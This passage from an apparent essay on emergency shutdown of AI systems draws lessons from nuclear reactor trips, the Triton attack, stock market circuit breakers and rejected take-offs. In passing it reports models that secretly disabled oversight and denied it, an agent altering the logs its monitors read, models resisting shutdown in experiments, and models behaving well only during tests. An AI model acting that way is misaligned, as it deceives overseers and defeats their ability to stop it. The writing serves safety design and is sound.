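A dangerous AI system could also lead all the officers to make the same mistake. Perez describes experiments in which models secretly disabled the mechanisms for overseeing them and then denied it when asked. If an agent has altered the logs that the officers read, three officers are not much better than one.

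Independent sources of evidence help more here than requiring more people to agree. The direct sensor feeds exposed the false alarm of November 1979 because the test software had not reached them. Nuclear reactors also rely on independent instruments, and often shut down when any two of four separate sensors read outside their limits.

Adding officers can make things worse if each one relies on the others. Suppose an officer working alone catches 90% of real dangers, but only 50% when she assumes a colleague will deal with them. Under one-of-three, three such officers together catch 87.5%, which is less than the one working alone. The riders who walked past the stop button at Davis station may have made a similar assumption.

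### The objector who can stop it again

Suppose the company lets any one of its three officers stop the system and lets a majority restart it. After an investigation, two officers restart it. The third is unconvinced and immediately stops it again, as the rules allow. She can do this after every restart, so the majority can't keep the system running.

If any k of n people can stop a system, a restart lasts only if fewer than k of them object, so at least n − k + 1 must accept it, whatever the rule for restarting is. With three officers, keeping the system running takes all three if any one can stop it, two if stopping takes two, and one if stopping takes all three.

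The company could openly require unanimity for a restart. If the three officers judged the system afresh, at least one would object to a safe system 14.3% of the time, and all three would accept a dangerous one 0.1% of the time. If a majority could restart it, a safe system would stay off 0.7% of the time and a dangerous one would restart 2.8% of the time. Unanimity looks attractive when the danger is great, but an officer who wrongly objects today will probably still object tomorrow, so a safe system might stay off until she changed her mind or left her job.

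A better rule might require an officer who has lost the vote to have new evidence, or a second signature, before she can stop the system again. But then someone must judge what counts as new evidence. If she was right the first time and has nothing to add, she can't stop the system again unless someone else signs.

The company could instead let a single officer's stop expire after, say, six hours unless a colleague renewed it. This limits the damage one mistaken person can do. But a dangerous system would restart automatically if the colleague could not be reached, so this rule suits only systems for which a missed stop would do relatively little harm.

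Offshore platforms presumably avoid this deadlock because workers may stop work only for an imminent danger. Disliking the explanation of a past danger is not enough to justify stopping work again.

### What economists say about waiting

So far the engineer has had only two options, but she could also stop the system, find out more and then decide. Economists have studied the value of doing this since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that an efficient policy would generally restrict projects that might do permanent environmental damage.

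Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument with land that its owner can develop now or later. Development is permanent, and by next year the owner will know how much the undeveloped land is worth. Suppose developed land will be worth 6 next year, and undeveloped land either 0 or 10 with equal probability. An owner who compares only the averages, 6 and 5, develops now. An owner who waits can preserve the land if it turns out to be worth 10 and develop it if it is worth 0, for an average of 8. Waiting is worth 2 more, so the owner should wait unless developing now would bring in more than 2 this year.

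Economists call this extra 2 the *option value* of waiting. Fisher proved that it can never be negative, but it can be zero. It exists only because the owner learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

The French economist Claude Henry reached much the same conclusion in 1974. Someone who expects to know more before choosing again should take a more reversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested this in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, and the results strongly supported it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the effect can fail when people strongly prefer a steady income over time, though this is probably a remote concern for a company deciding whether to stop one agent.

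Pausing an AI system is useful when it gives the engineer time to find out whether the system is dangerous. Suppose a one-day pause means a loss of 1, retiring the system for good means a loss of 50, and letting it run means a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous. The engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that it is. Letting it run then has an expected loss of 20, so she should let it run if her only alternative is to retire it. If a day's investigation would settle the question, pausing has an expected loss of 2, made up of 1 for the pause and 1 for the 2% chance of having to retire the system, so she should pause. But if the investigation would teach her nothing, pausing would add a loss of 1 and leave her with the same choice the next day.

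With these figures, a pause that settles the question is worthwhile once the danger exceeds about 0.1%, while retirement is worthwhile only above 5%. This is the best argument for setting a lower threshold for a pause than for a permanent shutdown. The company also has a reason to preserve the evidence when it stops a system. Perez warns that cutting the power may destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators need, which would make the pause useless.

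What people learn from a stop also has to stay useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in AI development, which are much longer than emergency stops. In its analysis, the value of a short pause depends on how much safety knowledge people gain and how much of it stays useful. Finding out why one AI model misbehaved may be worth little if the company is about to replace it with a very different one.

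### When stopping and restarting are themselves expensive

A stop can cause losses that do not depend on how long it lasts. Halting thousands of agents may leave half-finished payments and corrupted files, and engineers may need days to get everything running again. Suppose the shutdown itself causes a loss of 5 and the restart another 5. Each day offline loses 1, each day of running a dangerous system loses 1,000, and the engineer expects nothing to change for ten days. She should stop the system only if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 0.15%, because the benefit of ten days offline has to make up for the 5 lost in the shutdown. She should restart it only if that probability is below 0.05%. In between, she should leave the system as it is, whether it is on or off.

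Avinash Dixit analysed this gap for businesses in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989). A firm that must pay to enter a market will wait for a price well above its running costs, and once in, it will stay through some losses, because leaving and coming back would be expensive. Uncertainty widens the gap, since a low price may recover. Dixit found that the effect was significant even when switching costs were small.

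This partly supports people who want restarting to be harder than stopping, because a company should demand more assurance to restart a system than to leave it running. But switching costs also make stopping harder. Without them, the engineer in the example would have stopped the system at 0.1%.

Robert Pindyck, an economist who worked with Dixit, studied decisions in which both acting and failing to act have permanent consequences. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), he considers when a government should spend $2 billion, which it cannot get back, to end a source of pollution. The harm from each ton varies unpredictably from year to year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend acting once the harm reached $16 a ton. Pindyck calculates that, because the harm might later fall, the government should wait until it reaches $32, or nearly $60 if the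 harm is twice as volatile.

The permanence of the pollution has the opposite effect. The more slowly it disperses, the sooner the government should act. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes the same conflict, and Pindyck reports earlier work by Charles Kolstad in which the overall effect could favor acting either sooner or later.

So irreversibility alone isn't enough to decide whether to act quickly or wait. Pindyck's government can reasonably wait because it learns while the harm builds up gradually, and because it could not undo its decision to act. An engineer watching an agent that may copy itself elsewhere is in nearly the opposite position, since she can undo a stop but may lose the chance to stop the agent if she waits. The contrast is weaker for hospital software, because patients may die during an outage, and those deaths are as permanent as any harm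 the software might do.

### Getting from "recoverable" to "lower threshold"

The recoverability claim is only about C in the formula. If people can easily undo a false stop, C is small, but the threshold depends on how C compares with L. For a system that writes marketing copy, a day of running badly might do about as much damage as a day of being off. The threshold for stopping it would then be about 50%, however easily the company could switch it back on.

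The fact that a stop is recoverable therefore justifies stopping on weaker evidence when letting the system run could do much more damage than stopping it, and when the stop would prevent that damage. Under the same conditions, the comparison with nuclear weapons supports requiring less evidence for a stop than for a launch, because the irreparable error is a missed stop in one case and a mistaken launch in the other. The argument is stronger if people learn something from the pause, and weaker if switching costs are high.

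The fact that a stop can be undone does not by itself justify requiring fewer people to agree. In the example with three officers, a missed stop had to do about 500 times as much harm as a false one before it made sense to let one person decide. Letting one person decide also requires that few people hold that power and that they don't all depend on the same screen or login. A company that could not meet these conditions might do better to require two of three people to agree, even for a stop it could undo in minutes.

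Restarting an AI system requires stronger evidence than stopping it, since the company must be very sure the system is safe to restart it but only slightly worried to stop it. Restarting requires more signatures than stopping only if the company has already decided that a minority can stop the system. In that case, enough people must approve the restart that the remaining objectors are too few to stop the system again.

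This assumes that C stays small, which depends partly on the rules for restarting. If one officer can stop a system and there is no agreed way to overrule her, a stop that should have lasted a day may last a month, raising C from 1 to 30. With L at 1,000, the threshold for stopping then rises from 0.1% to about 3%. The engineer on night duty, with her estimate of one in 200 (0.5%), should then let the agent run.

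## Emergency shutdowns of nuclear and chemical plants

Decades ago, nuclear engineers had to work out how to stop a reactor within seconds when something looks wrong, and how to let its owners restart it without one nervous person keeping it off for a month. At American plants, a single operator can stop a reactor, but restarting it normally takes a review of what went wrong and the agreement of at least two people.

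### How a reactor trips

Engineers call the emergency shutdown of a reactor a *scram* or a *trip*. Control rods usually drop into the core, where they absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction. Either the instruments or an operator can order it, according to the NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, oversees American reactors.)

In a typical Westinghouse reactor, electric power holds 40 to 60 clusters of control rods above the core. The power passes through two switches called trip breakers, and the rods fall if either one opens. According to the *Westinghouse RPS System Description*, 16 conditions can open the breakers, including a rising neutron count, high or low pressure, and too little water in the steam generators. For ten of the 16, the breakers open when any two of four measurements pass a set limit.

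The two-of-four rule is a compromise between false and missed stops. A single failed sensor can neither shut down a healthy reactor nor keep a dangerous one running, and staff can test a sensor while the reactor runs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* explains that plants have several sensors to avoid needless shutdowns and to allow tests. False shutdowns still happen. In August 1979, staff at Turkey Point in Florida were running a test when a voltage spike on a second channel shut down Unit 4 from full power, according to the NRC's *Reactor Trips at Turkey Point Units 3 and 4* (1979). The test had presumably already set off the first channel, so the spike supplied the second signal needed for a shutdown.

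Some reactors arrange the four sensors in two pairs and trip only if at least one sensor in each pair signals a trip. This makes a missed stop slightly more likely than under a plain two-of-four rule. Two dead sensors in the same pair would block the trip, whereas under the plain rule the other two could still trigger it.

Westinghouse's designers used different rules in different parts of the system. During start-up, either of two neutron detectors can trip the reactor alone. A false stop does little harm at that stage, because the plant is producing little or no electricity, so the previous section's formula would also favour a lower threshold. The breakers follow a one-of-two rule too. Designers therefore guard against false alarms at the sensors, which are noisy, and against a failure to act at the breakers, which only have to open.

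The designers also made shutdown the default. Each breaker needs current in one of its coils to stay closed, so if that current fails, the reactor shuts down without a human decision.

Nuclear plant operators often trigger emergency reactor shutdowns, or scrams, themselves. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a trade site's tally of NRC data, lists 779 American scrams between January 2011 and 10 November 2026. Operators triggered 315 of them by hand, about 40%.

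### Salem and the rules for restarting

In February 1983, the automatic trip failed twice during startup of Unit 1 at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. On 22 February, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the instruments signaled a trip, but an operator tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment. On 25 February, the instruments signaled another trip and both trip breakers stayed closed. An operator shut the reactor down about 30 seconds later, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1*.

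The NRC counted the events of February 22 and 25, 1983, as failures of the automatic shutdown system in its *Transmittal of NUREG-0977 Relative to the ATWS Events at Salem Generating Station* (1983). The operator's quick manual shutdown on the first day seems to have hidden the fault, because the plant was starting up again three days later with the same breakers.

The device meant to open each breaker had stuck. What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event* attributes this to wear from improper maintenance. The plant had two breakers in case one failed, but the same poor maintenance had damaged both, much as three officers reading one dashboard can all make the same mistake. The operator's switch worked because it also triggered a second device on each breaker. The NRC then required plants with this type of breaker to connect the automatic signals to the second device too.

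In July 1983 the NRC wrote to the owners of every American reactor. Under the NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), staff had to fully understand the cause of an unplanned shutdown, and how the safety equipment had responded, before restarting. The NRC's reviewers later drew up guidelines from the best of the owners' replies. A review team should meet four conditions before anyone authorizes a restart:

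1. It has found the root cause and the sequence of events.
2. Staff have taken corrective action in the near term.
3. The major safety systems responded within their limits.
4. The review has not uncovered a new safety concern.

Under the guidelines, two people should sign off on the restart. One is the team leader, a manager at the level of shift supervisor or above who holds or has held a senior operator's licence. The other is an engineer with special training in how reactors behave when conditions change suddenly. If either refuses, the reactor stays off until a separate committee has reviewed the trip. Plants should also preserve the physical evidence.

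This partly solves the problem of the officer who stops a system again after every restart. Each reviewer can block a restart alone, but only until the committee has looked at the case. The committee gives the dissenter a second hearing and can overrule her without first deciding whether she has new evidence. However, convening a committee takes time.

Salem's owner adopted a similar scheme, in which the operations manager made the final decision. If nobody could positively determine the cause of a trip, the plant could still restart eventually, but the scheme required further investigation and a review of the results by a more senior committee.

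After an ordinary trip, the plant's owner decides when to restart, but after a serious one the regulator may have to agree. The NRC examined the Salem events before it allowed the plant to restart in 1983. According to GAO (1997), the audit office of the US Congress, the Cooper plant's operator shut it down in 1994 over safety concerns and could not restart it without the NRC's approval. A company that stops voluntarily may therefore lose control over when it restarts, which gives it a reason to hesitate before stopping. The outside check is probably still worth having when the owner's judgement was part of the problem.

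### What a trip costs

A trip costs the owner electricity sales. NukeWorker calculates that over the last five years reactors have taken about 11 days on average to get back to 95% power after a trip. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that lost 11 full days would produce 264,000 fewer megawatt-hours, worth about $10 million at $40 each. That is an upper estimate, since the reactor may run at reduced power for part of that time and may need repairs that the trip didn't cause.

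A scram also puts some strain on the plant, because hot metal cools quickly and pumps and valves that normally sit idle have to work. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) explains that the NRC treats a scram as a meaningful sign of how well a plant is running, partly because the disturbances behind it can challenge safety systems and operators. A false stop therefore carries a small safety risk of its own.

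Xenon buildup can then delay the restart. A running reactor produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135, which strongly absorbs neutrons. While the reactor runs, neutrons destroy much of the xenon. After a shutdown, the iodine keeps decaying and the xenon builds up, peaking after about ten hours and disappearing after about three days, according to *Xenon Summary*. If withdrawing the control rods can't compensate for the xenon, operators can't restart the reactor until enough of it decays. Designers normally keep neutron levels in power reactors low enough that the reactors can restart in reasonable time, according to *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)*.

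Canadian-designed CANDU reactors have a much stricter deadline for restarting. After a trip from full power, operators have 35 to 40 minutes to start the reactor again. If they miss that window, they must wait until about 35 hours after the trip, according to *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004). That is very little time to find a root cause, so a proper review will often turn a short outage into a day and a half. If the fault is in the turbine and not in the reactor, operators can instead hold the reactor at about 60% power and send the steam to a condenser. This wastes fuel, but it prevents the xenon from building up too far, so they can still return to full power.

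Regulators also count trips against a plant. The NRC tracks unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, which is roughly a year's running. Taiwan's regulator uses the same kind of indicator. Under the Nuclear Safety Commission's *The Thresholds of Performance Indicator*, a plant that scores above 3 leaves the normal band, and there are worse bands above 6 and 25. Three scrams in 7,000 hours would score 3, but three in 6,000 hours would score 3.5. The Callaway plant in Missouri had three unplanned scrams in the last nine months of 2020. GlobalSpec reported that the NRC moved it to closer oversight because it had also run for fewer hours than usual.

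Few plants get into this kind of trouble now. American reactors averaged 41 scrams a year in total over the last five full years, fewer than one for every two reactors, and had 19 in 2026 by 10 November. King puts the average since 2020 at about half that of 2000 to 2004, despite a slight rise up to 2024. The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top band for 2025, and none of the other five missed it because of scrams, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

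### Do people use the power to stop?

Some people in the industry worried early on that counting manual scrams would make operators reluctant to press the button and could lead to risky decisions in an emergency, according to the NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000). In response, the NRC ran a six-month trial of a replacement indicator, which counted any unplanned shutdown that took 15 minutes or less, however the operators achieved it. But the original indicator still counts all unplanned scrams, manual and automatic, and each one brings at least a follow-up inspection, according to *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), written on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

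The incentive to avoid trips may even have grown. King cites the fall in scrams as one reason to inspect plants less, and in March 2026 the NRC voted for a smaller inspection programme. Together with related changes, it will cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Fewer trips therefore now help bring lighter oversight for all plants. However, operators order 40% of the trips, which would be odd if they were afraid of adding to the count. The count can't settle whether the incentive deters them, because it leaves out the trips they should have ordered but did not.

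Evidence from other workplaces is less encouraging. Many companies give all their workers *stop-work authority*, meaning permission to halt unsafe work. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation if they used it. Workers also hold back because they are new, feel intimidated or face pressure from colleagues, according to SHRM, a human-resources association. For *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, Greenshields (2017) interviewed six people from safety-critical industries in Western Canada and found that the schemes do not operate as companies describe them. Six interviews are weak evidence for the title's claim, but the complaints are consistent.

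*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) draws on three months that one of the researchers spent inside a water utility, some of it riding along with six repair crews. The crews often stopped work, usually by handing the job to another crew. They didn't think of this as a safety decision, and they found it easy when they could present it as the best way to get the job done. Safety procedures sometimes made them consider stopping but rarely made them stop, because the next crew would have had the same problem.

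Havinga and colleagues conclude that companies might do better to give workers another way to complete a job, one they can arrange themselves, than to train them to be assertive. Such training has made people more willing to challenge their superiors in exercises, but researchers haven't found that the wider programmes improve safety. An earlier focus-group study by Weber and colleagues was more favourable to formal policies, since workers could cite them as the reason for stopping. The two findings are consistent if a policy helps people who already want to stop but does little for those who see no alternative to carrying on.

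Three things may explain why reactor operators trip their plants so readily. Their emergency procedures can call for a trip, so they don't have to defend a personal judgement. The grid keeps spare generating capacity for the sudden loss of a large plant. If an operator hesitates, the automatic system will often trip the reactor anyway. An AI engineer on night duty may have none of these. She would probably stop an agent sooner if she could immediately move its customers to an older model or a human team, and if written rules specified which behaviour requires a stop.

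### When the shutdown system is the danger

At Chernobyl, pressing the emergency shutdown button may have helped to blow up the reactor. Each control rod had a length of graphite hanging below it, which kept water out of the channel when operators raised the rod. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out that water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

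The effect was largest when nearly all the rods were out, as they were on 26 April 1986. Operators had withdrawn rods to compensate for xenon that had built up after hours of running at reduced power. They pressed the shutdown button at 1:23:40 a.m., and three seconds later emergency signals showed the power rising too fast, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

An international advisory group wrote in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) that the scram, or emergency shutdown, "may well have been the decisive contributory factor." But the reactor had other weaknesses, and a pump failure or a broken fuel channel could have triggered an almost identical accident. Some specialists think that boiling water at the bottom of the core had already started the power surge as the pumps slowed down. The group questioned whether it really mattered which weakness was the cause. It probably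 matters little for preventing a similar accident, but it does matter for judging the role of the shutdown button, because if the surge had already begun, not pressing the button would not have saved the plant.

Engineers had already found the problem in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants and said he would change the design, but he made no changes. Nobody imposed the planned restrictions on withdrawing the rods either. Most people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

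No authorization rule would have helped here. Requiring three signatures would only have delayed pressing the button, which everyone in the control room expected to make the reactor safer. Testing the shutdown in the conditions where an operator would most need it could have helped. An AI company that has only switched off an idle system has not done that test. It should rehearse a stop while its agents are busy, with the people on duty taking part.

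Refineries and chemical plants have their own emergency shutdown systems, usually separate controllers that halt the process when conditions become hazardous. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) describe these as a standard form of the kill switch that politicians now want for AI. In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed a program known as Triton. American prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over it in an indictment made public in 2022. They alleged that he and his accomplices had designed the program to stop the safety system from working while the plant appeared to be running normally. The program instead caused a fault that led the controllers to shut the plant down twice, and nobody was hurt.

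The intruders apparently wanted to keep the safety system from stopping the plant when it became dangerous, and did not intend to cause a shutdown. The controllers protected the plant because, by default, they responded to the fault by shutting it down. If they had kept running, the owners might have learned of the tampering only in an emergency. Even so, the first shutdown did not expose the intruders. As at Salem, people restarted the plant without finding what was wrong with the system that was supposed to stop it, and a second shutdown followed. A review after an AI stop should therefore cover the stop mechanism and its logs as well as the model.

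### What an AI company can copy

The basic arrangement carries over well to AI. A company can let one person on duty stop a system, but require two named people to agree on the cause before restarting it, with a committee to settle disagreements. It can also copy the plants' mixture of rules by requiring two independent warnings before an automatic stop and providing two separate ways to carry it out. This depends on the company deciding in advance who sits on the committee, and on its staff being able to reach those people quickly.

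The safe state is harder to carry over to AI systems. Engineers know that a safely stopped reactor has its control rods inserted and water carrying away the remaining heat. Even this state must be maintained. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down after the tsunami cut power to their cooling systems. Switching off a hospital's AI system may be unsafe if the staff have forgotten how to work without it.

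Reactor engineers also know what to measure. Two of the Westinghouse trips are meant to keep one ratio above 1.30: the heat that would cause cooling to break down, divided by the heat the fuel is actually giving off. AI companies have no agreed quantity like this, so they must set limits knowing much less about where the danger begins. Their warnings are also less independent of the system being monitored, since some AI models have disabled oversight mechanisms in experiments. Nuclear engineers can also learn from decades of trips, while AI companies have had only a handful of serious stops, most of them recent.

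The biggest difficulty may be the requirement to find the cause. Salem's investigators could take a breaker apart and see the worn mechanism. An AI company can often find the faulty permission or missing barrier that let an agent misbehave, but it may be unable to explain why the model tried to. If the company applied the 1983 rule literally, it might never restart anything. Salem's procedure for unexplained trips is a more useful guide, because more senior people decide whether to restart after a further investigation. Those people would have to rely heavily on how the model behaves in tests, and a model that can recognize a test might behave well only during tests.

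## Stock market halts and rejected take-offs

Operators can shut down a reactor at almost any moment without putting many people at risk. Timing matters more when halting stock trading or rejecting a take-off. Traders may rush to sell if they see a halt coming, and a pilot who brakes a few seconds too late may run off the end of the runway.

### How a market halt works

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6%. The exchanges responded by adopting *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading after a steep fall to give investors time to gather information. Under the current American rules, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. Trading stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

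A computer system checks the index against the three limits every second, and when the index crosses one, the exchanges halt trading in every share without needing an official's approval. Reopening after a 15-minute halt is also automatic. Orders collect while the market is closed, and each share starts trading again with an auction. These details come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and several large trading firms wrote at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator.

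A market restarts after a halt without anyone finding out what went wrong, whereas a reactor's owner normally has to find the cause of a shutdown before restarting. Restarting a market this way is reasonable if the danger is panic, which may pass with time. But taking an AI agent offline for fifteen minutes would not fix whatever made it break into other people's computers.

The American circuit breakers had tripped on only one day, in 1997, before the pandemic tripped them four times in ten days.

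| Date (2020) | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The third halt came one second after trading started at 9:30, before most of the shares in the index had opened. Futures on the index also kept trading briefly after each halt, because staff at the Chicago exchange where they trade had to stop them by hand. This took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime.

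The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Prices swung less after each reopening, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt ending. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and prices might have settled anyway. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working as it neared the limit. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, he told Vereckey that the market probably would have been fine without the halts.

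### China's four-day experiment

China introduced its own circuit breaker on Monday 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end it for the day. The index fell 7% that Monday. On Thursday it fell 5% by 9:42 a.m., and when trading resumed after the pause, the loss reached 7% in about two minutes. The market closed 29 minutes after it opened, with only about 14 minutes of trading.

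The regulator withdrew the rule that night. In a statement quoted in Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, it denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump but admitted that the rule did more harm than good. Investors had sold faster as the index approached a limit, a pattern economists call the *magnet effect*.

A falling currency and the approaching end of a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders were also pushing prices down that week. But the limits were badly chosen. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a Bank of Finland review, notes that they would have stopped trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone. They were also close together, so a trader who came back from the 15-minute pause knew that another fall of two percentage points would stop her from selling until the next day.

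The United States had made a similar mistake. On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell about 4.5% and trading stopped for half an hour. When trading resumed, the index fell to the next limit, at about 7%, within 24 minutes, and the market closed for the day. The SEC's staff found that falls as large as the first had happened on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges raised the limits to 10%, 20% and 30%. A 9% plunge in May 2010 did not trigger a halt, and the exchanges then lowered the limits to their present levels.

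### Why traders rush towards a halt

In an early theoretical paper, *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) argued that traders bring their trades forward when they fear a halt, which can make prices move further.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a fuller model to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, a halt forces investors to keep whatever shares they hold, even if bad news arrives during it. Because that is risky, they want to hold fewer shares when trading stops. Others will buy the shares they sell only at a lower price, which brings the market closer to the limit that triggers a halt. A halt becomes more likely, and investors have another reason to sell.

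They then looked for this pattern in trading data from 2013 to 2020 for a heavily traded S&P 500 futures contract. As the index approached a limit, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. Prices swung faster still when the index was very close to the limit. The pattern matches the model's prediction, though some of it may have come from the bad news itself, since markets are usually more volatile when they are falling.

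The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at the 7% and 13% limits, noting that the index fell about 6.1% on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7%, and 12.2% on 16 March without reaching 13%. Two near misses are weak evidence, because a magnet effect would make a halt more likely, not certain. The World Federation of Exchanges' *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* also reports evidence against the effect, though the federation represents the exchanges that operate the halts. For China, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Wang, Kim and colleagues, found that the two days of halts had delayed prices in reaching the right level and made the market more volatile. The effect is probably real when limits are tight, and small or absent when they are wide.

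### Evidence that halts help

Some of the best evidence for halts comes from London, where the exchange stops trading in a single share for five minutes if its price jumps too far. Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018), in *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, compared these halts with cases in which a share's price moved almost far enough to trigger one. After a halt, other shares became easier to trade and their prices swung less. The comparison makes it less likely that this would have happened without the halt.

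*Catching a falling knife*, a study by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, examines 51 trading halts in London that followed sudden price falls. Trading conditions worsened just before and during the halts, then recovered quickly. Trading did not move to rival venues during the halts, and largely dried up there too. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show that the halts caused the recovery.

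*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a study of March 2020, found that price swings and trading costs rose immediately after the market reopened. But more people traded, and in particular bought shares that had fallen a lot. The study concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) are less favourable to halts that follow the release of economic statistics. Prices tended to overshoot after these halts, even though the news gave them good reason to move.

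Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare a crashing market to a run on a bank. Each investor sells because she expects the others to sell, and a halt could stop this. But the same fear of being last out drives the magnet effect, the rush to sell before an expected halt, so a halt might end one run and start another. Chen and colleagues find that circuit breakers leave investors worse off overall when most people trade to share risks sensibly, and better off when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

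### What an expected stop does to the people it affects

The formula for the evidence threshold assumes that the stopping rule doesn't affect the probability of danger. Because of the magnet effect, it can, so a company that lowers its threshold to catch more emergencies may also cause some of them.

The evidence comes from traders, so applying it to AI is an inference. Suppose a regulator announced that it would suspend a model after a fifth serious incident. After the fourth, customers might rush to finish long jobs, perhaps with fewer checks, and someone with access to the model's weights might copy them. The company might also become more reluctant to classify anything as an incident. The AI system might react too, as some models did in the shutdown experiments.

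People have less reason to rush to act before a stop if it will do them little harm. A short pause with a known end, and a backup service in the meantime, would remove much of the motive to rush. A company that starts with a pause and then moves to a long shutdown should set the two triggers far apart, which China's stock market did not do. The company also needn't warn a user before suspending their account. But a known end is suitable only for a pause to check something, not for a stop over a serious danger.

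Chen also advises regulators not to rely on price alone, and suggests looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working. An AI company could likewise stop an agent for trying to get a password it isn't authorized to have, and not merely for being unusually active, which may only reflect high customer demand.

### Stopping an aircraft on the runway

Before each take-off the crew work out a speed called *V1*, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. It is the highest speed at which they can begin to stop and still expect to stay on the runway. Above V1, an aircraft that loses an engine can still take off, so airlines train pilots to continue the take-off and come back to land.

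An aircraft on its take-off run quickly loses the chance to stop, as a simplified calculation shows. If it accelerates at a constant rate *a* and brakes at a constant rate *b*, it covers v²/2a in reaching speed v and another v²/2b in stopping. Suppose *a* is 2 metres per second per second and *b* is 3. An aircraft that starts braking at 50 metres per second (about 97 knots) uses about 1,040 metres of runway in total. At 75 metres per second (about 146 knots), it uses about 2,340 metres. If the pilot keeps accelerating for one more second before braking, the aircraft needs about another 125 metres.

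Pilots therefore need a better reason to stop as they go faster. American training slides on the website of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, list eight reasons to stop at low speed, including a burst tyre, an odd noise and a system failure. At high speed, the only reasons left are an engine failure, a fire, or an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly. According to SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, Airbus recommends continuing after a single tyre failure within 20 knots of V1 if nothing else seems damaged, partly because a burst tyre weakens braking. Above V1, crews should stop only if they have strong reason to believe the aircraft will not fly.

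The captain usually decides whether to reject a take-off, whichever pilot is flying. Air traffic controllers can also tell a crew to stop, for example when another aircraft is on the runway. In one Dutch case, the first officer was flying a Boeing 737 and rejected the take-off above V1 because he thought the aircraft was unsafe to fly. The airline's procedures allowed only the captain to make that decision. The captain took over the controls and finished the stop. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the aircraft stopped 500 metres from the end of the runway, that nobody was hurt, and that Dutch investigators neither faulted nor condoned the first officer's choice.

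Another first officer stopped a Boeing 777 by mistake at London Gatwick in June 2024. When the aircraft reached V1, he pulled back the thrust levers instead of moving his hand to the control column. He briefly pushed them forward again, then rejected the take-off. The aircraft stopped with about 700 metres to spare and its brakes caught fire, according to an incident summary that Masson posted on the European aviation regulator's website. The officer could not explain what he had done.

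### Accidents after late stops

The main American study covers about 430 million jet take-offs between 1958 and 2003. Crews rejected 143,000 of them, or one in 3,000, and 97 of those rejected take-offs ended in accidents or incidents, according to AIN (2015), an aviation news service. The training slides class 82% of the 97 as avoidable. In more than half, the crew began to stop above V1.

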